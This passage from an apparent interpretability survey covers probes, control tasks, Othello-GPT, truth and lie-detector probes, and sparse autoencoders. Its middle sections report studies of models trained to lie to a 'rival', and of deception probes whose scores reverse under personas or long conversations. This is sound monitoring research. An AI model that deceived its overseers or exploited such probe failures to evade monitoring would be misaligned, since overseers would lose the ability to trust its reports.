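This defeats the repaired argument for properties that the text determines, because each state corresponds to one text, and so to one value of the property, except where rounding merges two states. Transformers therefore do have a one-to-one match, but it pairs states with complete texts rather than with values of a feature. The match also depends on the inputs being restricted to texts. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), typical language models are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, because they contain operations that send different vectors to the same output.

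Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe can't fail because the information is missing. They are right about exact states, so the violin in the earlier example must leave some trace at the final full stop. But that trace may be far too faint to use. At the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts in the test were only 0.001 apart. The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so we learn almost nothing about a network from the fact that *some* decoder exists.

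### Limiting the decoder

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) noted that a sufficiently powerful probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from states that preserve all the information in the input. To find out how much of a probe's success came from its own capacity to learn, they trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the states of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. They compared this with a control task, for which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

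| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one learns meaningless tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the states are organised by part of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

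Researchers still use such controls, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will help. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

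Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags cannot be encoded in the states. This is a good point, because a control tag depends only on the word, and the state carries information about which word it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes a little too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the states genuinely encode a property. High selectivity rules out the explanation that the probe could have memorised any labels equally well, but the probe might still be using something that merely correlates with the property.

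Using the most accurate probe makes sense if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments suggest why that may be the wrong aim. BERT's states should in theory contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word alone, yet their probes got more out of BERT than out of fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning the decoder from limited data and call for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction".

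One such account already existed. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had proposed a theory of *usable* information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied to probes. It replaces the ideal observer with the best decoder from a chosen family 𝒱:

H𝒱(T | R) = the lowest average of −log f(T | R) that any f in 𝒱 can reach

I𝒱(R → T) = H𝒱(T) − H𝒱(T | R)

Here f(T | R) is the probability that the decoder f assigns to the correct value. The measure equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible function, and the information a linear probe can extract if 𝒱 contains only linear probes. For the lamp whose state is (F XOR C, C), the mutual information is one bit, but a linear probe can extract none of it.

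Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with an encrypted document. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the original, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the original is far more informative to any realistic reader. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can therefore increase as a network processes its input, and a probe can measure this increase. On this view, Pimentel and colleagues' theorem means that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, not that probing is pointless.

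The same framework helps compare ELMo's layers. Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe the word's context-free vector along with the state, so the state had to supply only what the word alone did not. When the probe received only the state, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about part of speech than the word vector, and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. With both inputs, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

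*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a probe's complexity adds to the total. Neither approach determines which family of decoders is correct. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. The argument for linear decoders is that each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the state, so it can use a linearly stored feature directly.

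### Othello and the wrong label

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

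Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong for more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% for linear probes of an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the untrained copy. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

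Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler explanation. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both, so what matters is whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

m = c·t

is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. If the network stores m along some direction, that direction gives c on Black's turns and −c on White's. The same reading means "black" on one move and "white" on the next.

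A linear probe for colour has to use one set of weights for both cases, so the two cancel out. It can still recognise empty squares. About 53% of squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified those and guessed the colour of the rest would be right for roughly 76.5% of squares (53 + 47/2). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports about 75% for linear colour probes and up to 98.7% for nonlinear ones. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%.

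The nonlinear probe could succeed with the old labels because c = m·t, and the network's states also contain information about whose turn it is. Nanda suspects the probe extracted m and t and combined them, which would mean it did part of the computation itself. He also trained linear probes on only the odd or only the even moves. They were nearly perfect on those moves, and worked reasonably well on the others once he reversed their answers. An experimenter who had tested only Black's turns would have concluded that the network represents colour linearly, but the same probe would have failed on White's turns.

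So the board was always linearly recoverable from the states, but the probe needed a different label. The claim that "the network stores this feature linearly" is therefore about both a decoder and a label. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. Its code is nonlinear for distance but linear for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

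"Mine" and "yours" have a meaning independent of the network, and the relabelled probes had to succeed on games they were not trained on, so the new labels were more than an arbitrary way to rescue the linear representation hypothesis after a linear probe failed. According to Nanda, the outcome was also in doubt, since the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was working on top of a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written the original paper, expected a truly nonlinear one. The onion codes that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks are evidence that the hypothesis can fail.

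Neither set of probe scores proves that the network uses the board. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the states until their nonlinear probe's output indicated a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the states at every layer, which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

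These results are strong causal evidence that the network's predictions depend on its record of the board. They do not settle how it stores the board, since edits based on the nonlinear colour probe worked about as well as edits based on the linear one. Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did, so the network may also have a shortcut that doesn't rely on the complete board. Edits to the board still changed its predictions at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits.

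### Predicting states from features

A probe may succeed by using a tiny part of the state. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, 10A and B, where A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A probe can read B perfectly from the second number. But 10A has a variance of 100 and B has a variance of 1, so B accounts for only 1/101, or about 1%, of the state's total variance.

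Shen and colleagues measure this share with an encoding probe, which predicts the state from a list of features rather than the reverse. They use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, and report the *unexplained variance*, the fraction of the variation in the states that the prediction misses. They then refit the regression without one set of features and see how much the unexplained variance rises. This also helps with features that tend to occur together. If grammatical categories add nothing to a regression that already includes the word, a decoder that reads those categories may only be recognising words.

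The main example is wav2vec2, a transformer that processes recorded speech. Linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Leaving the speech sounds out of the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker, which suggests that the speech sounds matter more to the states. The two accuracies can't be compared to determine which matters more, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

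The contrast was greater in a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers. In its top layers, all the features together explained most of the variation in the states, but the features other than speaker identity explained almost none. Leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference, although a decoder could still detect them in the states with some success. In BERT, words and grammar each contributed independently, and words contributed more.

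Unexplained variance is sensitive to *one value, several states*, unlike a decoder's accuracy. If each combination of feature values always produced the same state, a sufficiently flexible encoding probe could predict every state exactly. The speaker-trained model comes fairly close to this in its top layers, where the states of one speaker must lie near one another. A decoding probe only needs them to stay apart from the states of other speakers.

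Shares of variance depend on which features the researcher includes and how many numbers describe each one, and a linear encoding probe can miss nonlinear effects. The method is also purely observational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that accounts for 1% of the variation in a state may still determine everything the network does next. In the example above, the next layer could multiply B by 1,000 and ignore A.

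## Directions whose meaning changes within a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes that classify answers as factual or not keep working as a conversation goes on (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). After a few turns, their probes could score wrong answers higher than right ones.

### Following a direction through a conversation

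The main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "no" were right equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

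The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" as though it had already replied, and recorded its state at the answer token. The external feature is therefore whether the given answer is factual, and the probe can also score answers the model would never give. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and tested it on the rest.

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, before the logistic function turns it into a probability. If a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, then

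margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If a question's factual answer scores 3 and its wrong answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the same question adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe scores the wrong answers higher on balance. A shift that affects both answers equally does not change the margin. The conversation about consciousness lowered the scores of all answers somewhat, which could push factual answers below a monitor's fixed threshold even where the margin stayed positive.

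### Opposite day and a more robust probe

The first test was a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted assistant agrees and gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. After this script, the model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin of a probe trained without such scripts became negative, and a similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. The effect also appeared, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

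This probe may have tracked the answer the model is supposed to give rather than the factually correct one. The two usually match because developers train chat models to answer truthfully. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day script, always labelled by the real facts, so that its direction had to separate factually right answers from wrong ones in both situations.

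They then replayed two longer conversations, neither of which Gemma had produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The model's own answers changed mainly on the topic of the conversation:

| Model's accuracy on questions about | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
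|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Its own identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The second probe showed a similar pattern, even though it had been trained on opposite day. Its margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but its margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The chakra conversation is the clearer of the two cases, because the other involves questions about a model's experiences, and people can dispute whether "No" is the factual answer to those.

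A similar reversal occurred when the researchers gave Gemma the user's turns from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, so the effect did not depend on another model's words. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not become positive.

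Openly fictional stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it only somewhat more. The reversals were also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because smaller models make less use of their context in general.

Lampinen and colleagues also intervened along a different direction. They trained a regression on the state just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes", then pushed states along the resulting direction. In an empty context, this made the model more likely to say "yes" to chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "no". The effect on questions about consciousness was more consistent across the conversation.

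### Two readings of a reversed direction

In the reversal, the same probe score, a single number computed from the state, can correspond to different values of the feature. The full states still differ, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost never produce exactly the same one. The rest of the state may therefore still indicate which conversation the model is in, and even which answer is true.

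One explanation is that the network records whether an answer is factual, but changes how it encodes this as the conversation develops, so that a position that went with "true" at the start later goes with "false". A fixed decoder would then fail even though the label is right.

The other explanation is that the label is wrong. The direction always represents the same property, but that property is something like "the current role would assert this", which matches factual truth in ordinary use. The colour probes on Othello-GPT failed for a similar reason until Nanda relabelled the discs.

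The wrong-label explanation fits most of the conversation results well. A speaker who believes in chakras still knows that sound can't cross a vacuum, so generic answers should keep their scores. When a speaker changes sides in an argument, the scores should reverse. A novelist who invents a civilisation inside the Sun does not assert that it exists. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation.

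The second probe complicates this explanation but does not refute it. Its training data separated the factual answer from the answer the instructions called for. However, someone playing opposite day still knows the real answers, so the data did not separate the facts from what the current role takes to be true. A probe that tracked the role's beliefs would pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakra conversation. Nobody has yet shown that the second probe learned to track those beliefs, since the researchers did not train a probe with them as labels.

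The intervention may not be better evidence for an unstable code, because later layers can use the same information differently, which changes a direction's effect without changing its meaning. Suppose a network plays opposite day by working out the true answer and then reversing it. Strengthening its representation of "the true answer is yes" would make it say "no" more often, even though that representation's meaning hadn't changed.

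Other experiments show that context can rearrange internal states. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) uses a task from Park and colleagues in which a model reads a random walk over a graph, such as a grid, whose points are words. As the walk gets longer, the states of words that are neighbours on the graph generally become more alike. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that the model hardly distinguished valid next steps from invalid ones with a short context, but learned the layout with longer contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers trained by reinforcement learning to move around a grid, and found states that had no spatial order at first but came to resemble the grid with experience within a single context.

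Two words can be neighbours in one walk and far apart in another, so a decoder that learned each word's position from the first walk would be wrong in the second. The model's code for the words changes even though its weights don't, and relabelling the old decoder's output would not fix the error. But the layout exists only in the context, whereas the model learned facts about sound and vacuums during training. The grid experiments therefore show that a code can change, but not whether the code for factual truth does.

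### Training where the labels disagree

A simple example shows how a probe can reverse while factual truth remains perfectly readable. Let T be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let R be +1 if the current role would give that answer and −1 otherwise. Suppose the state is (T, 3R). In ordinary contexts T and R are equal, so the probe sees only (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Starting from zero, it learns weights in the ratio 1 to 3, and its score is proportional to

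T + 9R

If the role then rejects the truth, R equals −T, so the score becomes −8T and is wrong for every answer. If the training data contains equal numbers of examples from both kinds of context, the contributions of R cancel and the probe learns to measure only T.

Negation is a real example. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on sentences about cities that contained no negation. In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, with false ones above true ones, and they generalised well only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues credit the earlier discovery of this failure to Levinstein and Herrmann, whose paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* questioned early claims to read a model's beliefs. Bürger and colleagues traced the failure to a direction that mixed truth with whether the sentence contained "not", and separated the two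 by adding negated sentences to the training data.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game around the same ambiguity. The prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. On rival trials they are opposites, and therefore

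AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

where AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, by rewarding it, until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 on average for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same states.

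A score near zero is therefore not evidence that a deceptive model has erased the truth. However, the probe with the perfect score may be reading a stored copy of the bit, which the prompt contains, and the mixed training set may also have helped because it was about twice as large. The records also lack the mixed probes' scores on new ally trials, so they don't show that one probe works for both roles. Pushing the states along the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths tested, so there was little sign that the network relied on that direction.

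The same paper shows that probes can be equally accurate on ordinary training data and still differ sharply on other cases. Jayabahu tested two probes on one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on that prompt, and the other was trained on a different prompt and then left unchanged. Both were 100% accurate on ally trials, but on the same rival trials they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively. Lampinen and colleagues used one unchanged probe throughout each conversation, so retraining can't explain the reversals they found.

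### Lie detectors and personas

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a broader test with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They collected 8,916 responses from three models and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 evaluation of lie detectors by Kretschmar and colleagues, as having already shown that existing deception probes can fail to generalise.

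At first, most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came from the ordinary assistant and every false one from a persona, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then placed both answers under the persona's prompt. The AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 for one probe, which reads the model's internal state after the model is asked whether it has just lied. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in the DeepMind experiments, another probe's AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

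To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicts with one other property at a time. In one test, the prompt says that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. In another, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe must score "(13)" higher than "[11]", even though only the wrong answer uses the required brackets.

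They also trained a new probe on true and false statements in a chat format, both plain and negated, as with one of the earlier probes. The main addition was a set of questions with instructions to give the factually wrong answer, which resembles the opposite-day training of Lampinen and colleagues.

| AUROC for the truth | Wrong-answer instructions in training? | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
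|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers under the persona's prompt | No | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| | Yes | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Truth against a character's private belief | No | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| | Yes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Truth against the required format | No | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| | Yes | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.000 means that on Gemma 3 the earlier probe ranked every answer that matched the character's false belief above every correct one. After the change in training, a linear probe on the same model almost always ranked them correctly. On Llama, the new probe also scored 0.978 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, so the same weights worked with and without a persona. These results are strong evidence against the claim that no fixed linear decoder can recover factual truth once a model adopts a role.

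The result has limits. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored lowest on the wizard persona, at 0.693. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on every test of a single property but only 0.171 under the persona prompts, so the tests must have missed something that affects the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues also used single questions, though they acknowledge that models often drift into such personas over long conversations.

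*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with other kinds of truth. Its probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the user asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all these cases worked on all of them. However, in the pretend-dishonesty case the labels counted true statements as lies, because they broke the user's request. The joint probe therefore tracks something closer to honesty in context than to factual truth. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that the full weights of probes for lying and for agreeing with a mistaken user were almost unrelated, but that the probes transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 in a Gemma model when restricted to a smaller set of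 shared directions.

### When role-play leaves the truth direction alone

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. The prompts produced the intended character in every identity test, but the probe's scores changed little. The false statements that the figure would have accepted scored somewhat higher than those the figure would have rejected, but did not reach the range of true statements. A direction that separated these two kinds of false statement was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

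In this setting, the truth probe did not track what the role would assert. That counts against the wrong-label explanation as a general account of truth directions, though the explanation may still be right about the probes in the DeepMind experiments. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly presented the statements as the user's words, whereas Lampinen and colleagues presented the answers as the model's own. That difference alone probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the results changed little when the statements were placed in the model's turn. The studies also used different models, and a prompt that describes Darwin differs from a long conversation in which the model has already made strange claims.

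Training the model can have a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. Fine-tuning on a historical persona raised the scores of claims that person would have accepted by only 0.05. Training changes the model's weights, so these results are not evidence about what happens within a single conversation.

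Context can also affect probe scores without any role-play. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a statement and found that probe scores responded to them, as they should if the context changes what is true. But the scores often changed even when the added sentences should have made no difference. Unless experimenters work out beforehand which answers the context should change, they may not be able to tell a correct response to new evidence from a reversal caused by irrelevant text.

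### Separating the two explanations

A direct test would need many long conversations in which factual truth, the role's beliefs and the answer the instructions call for differ from one another. Researchers could train one probe for each on some of the conversations and test it, without retraining, on the others. If the direction from the original experiment matched the role's beliefs in every new conversation, including those where it classified true statements as false and false ones as true, its original label was wrong. If it matched neither the role's beliefs nor the facts, or matched the role's beliefs only in some conversations, an unstable code would be more likely. A probe trained on factual truth across the varied conversations could show whether the facts remained linearly readable in new ones.

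The existing conversation study can't settle this. Lampinen and colleagues used few conversations and a narrow range of concepts because each conversation needed its own set of questions. They did not find the mechanism behind the reversals, and they concede that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. Their main probes read states after the answer had appeared, so they don't provide a straightforward test of whether those states help produce it. They separately intervened before the answer, but used a different direction.

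## What sparse-feature decoding has to assume

The probes in those conversations may have failed because the researchers chose the wrong label. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so that problem can arise only later, when someone interprets its latents. But the autoencoder relies on assumptions about the entire internal state, and a probe doesn't need most of them.

### Four assumptions about internal states

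The equations of a sparse autoencoder, and the way researchers use it, rest on four assumptions:

1. Each state is approximately a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, with no negative weights.
2. Only a few directions contribute to any one state.
3. The same dictionary of directions serves every token of every text.
4. A latent has the same meaning whenever it is active.

The first three assumptions concern only vectors. External features are involved only in the fourth, when a person or another model labels the latents, and training does not test that assumption.

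If a sparse autoencoder reconstructed every state exactly, it would match states and codes one to one. The encoder gives each state only one code, and two different states couldn't share a code because the decoder would rebuild both as the same vector. But this match is between two descriptions of the network's activity, and it could hold even if no latent corresponded to anything in the text.

The usual encoder also assumes that the latents' directions are nearly at right angles, because it computes all the activations in one step. Suppose its weights point along the latents' own directions, and two of these are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). In the state (1, 0), the second latent gets a score of 0.6, although its direction contributes nothing. A threshold above 0.6 would silence it here, but also in states where it makes a real but weak contribution. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel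 and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs on images of handwritten digits and found that the four usual ones tend to learn dictionaries whose directions overlap little. The fifth chooses one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, much like the decoder that could read the layered codes of small recurrent networks. It learned a more overlapping dictionary and reconstructed the images better with the same number of active latents.

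### Two dictionaries for the same states

Even if the assumptions about states hold exactly, they may not determine the dictionary. Suppose the first number in a state is 1 when a word begins with S, and the second is 1 when the word is "short". The second can't be 1 unless the first is, so the possible states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Assume these are equally frequent and the autoencoder's constant c is zero. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B has (1, 0) and (1, 1).

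| Word | State | Activations with A | Activations with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "snake" | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every state exactly. Across the three states, A uses 0, 1 and 2 active latents and B uses 0, 1 and 1, so the averages are 1 and 2/3. A penalty on the number of active latents therefore favours B. A penalty on the sum of the activations also favours B, even if every direction must have length 1. That constraint raises B's second activation to √2, but its average total is still only about 0.80, compared with 1 for A. An ordinary encoder can compute B's code as easily as A's, since B's activations for a state (x, y) are max(0, x − y) and max(0, y).

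Most people would call A the correct dictionary, because it has one latent for each feature. In B, the first latent is active for "snake" and silent for "short", so it misses one of the two states in which the word begins with S. An annotator who looked only at the inputs that activate it would probably label it "begins with S". But the latent can be silent whether or not the word begins with S, so a decoder that reads only this latent is right at most two thirds of the time. A linear probe on the state itself, with weights (1, 0), reads the feature perfectly.

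Researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrow latent responds to some of the inputs that the broad one would otherwise respond to. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 with the same example, words that begin with S. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an inactive latent is therefore not evidence that the information is absent.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that the example is typical. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. The proof assumes a penalty on the sum of the activations and considers which small changes to a dictionary would reduce the total loss. For two latents whose directions meet at an angle θ, no such change exists only if

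lowest u ≤ −cos θ ≤ highest u

where u is the activation of one latent in the states where the other is silent. Before the comparison, one subtracts that latent's average activation and rescales the result so that silence counts as −1.

In dictionary A, the latent for "short" is always silent when the latent for S is, so u can only be −1. A would then pass only if cos θ were 1, meaning that its two directions were identical. They are at right angles, so −cos θ is 0 and A fails. In dictionary B, when either latent is silent, the other is silent in one state and active in another, so u takes the values −1 and 2. B's directions meet at 45 degrees, so −cos θ is about −0.71, which lies between those values, and B passes. Passing doesn't by itself prove that B is optimal.

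### Splitting, and labels that fail on new text

A related effect, feature splitting, appears when researchers train larger dictionaries on the same states. A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one might have separate latents for geometry and topology but none for mathematics in general. The missing latent doesn't show that the network lacks a general representation of mathematics. Once each branch has its own latent, that latent can encode both the branch and mathematics in general, so activating a general latent as well would only add to the sparsity penalty.

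Dorrell also works out what happens in the limit of adding more latents. Whenever a state needs two active latents, a new latent that points straight at that state can represent it with less total activation, just as a single activation of 5 was less than a 3 and a 4 combined in the earlier example. With enough latents, every state could have its own, except that states on the same ray from the constant c could share one. Such a dictionary would be a list of examples rather than of features. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than training examples, so they don't reach this point, but the best set of latents still depends on how many the researcher allows.

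Dorrell tested the theory on a real model, GPT-2 Small, using an existing autoencoder for layer 8 trained on web text. None of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. But violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, and to computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active so widely in French text that it was on whenever a latent for "as" and "like" was. Another latent responded to islands and beaches in web text, and to nested indentation in code.

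A latent can mean one thing in the training data and another elsewhere, even though its direction hasn't changed. Labels are also unlikely to stay reliable throughout a single conversation, since Lampinen and colleagues saw the readings along fixed probe directions reverse mid-conversation.

### Different runs, different latents

If a network contained one true set of features and training always found it, two autoencoders trained on the same states would learn the same dictionary, only in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and found that the dictionaries differed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). How much they differ depends partly on the autoencoder's design and on the measure used. Song and colleagues argued in the same year that TopK autoencoders, which cap the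 number of active latents, learn fairly stable dictionaries.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that even a perfectly stable dictionary would not guarantee stable codes. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and a cap of two active latents. The state (1.4, 1.4) is then

1.4·(1, 0) + 1.4·(0, 1) = 1·(0.6, 0.8) + 1·(0.8, 0.6)

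so two encoders could report entirely different latents for it, both with perfect reconstruction.

A condition from the theory of signal recovery rules this out. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and let k be the cap. The condition is that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for some δ below 1 and every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. If two codes gave the same state, their difference v would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and Dv would be zero. The left-hand inequality then forces v to be zero as well, so the codes must be identical.

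A dictionary of 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion pairs alone, so checking every combination of latents is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that this makes both the dictionary and the codes nearly unique if the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the states densely, and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They also report that two modified autoencoders designed with this theory in mind were more stable and reconstructed the states better than standard TopK autoencoders.

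The demand for varied combinations is a serious restriction, because every latent must have two codes that share it and no other latent. In dictionary A, any two codes that share the latent for "short" also share the latent for S. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover A, or any other dictionary in which a narrow latent never appears without a broad one. Where the guarantee does apply, it means only that repeated runs will agree, and they could agree perfectly on dictionary B. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement as a prerequisite for finding a network's true features, not as proof of having found them.

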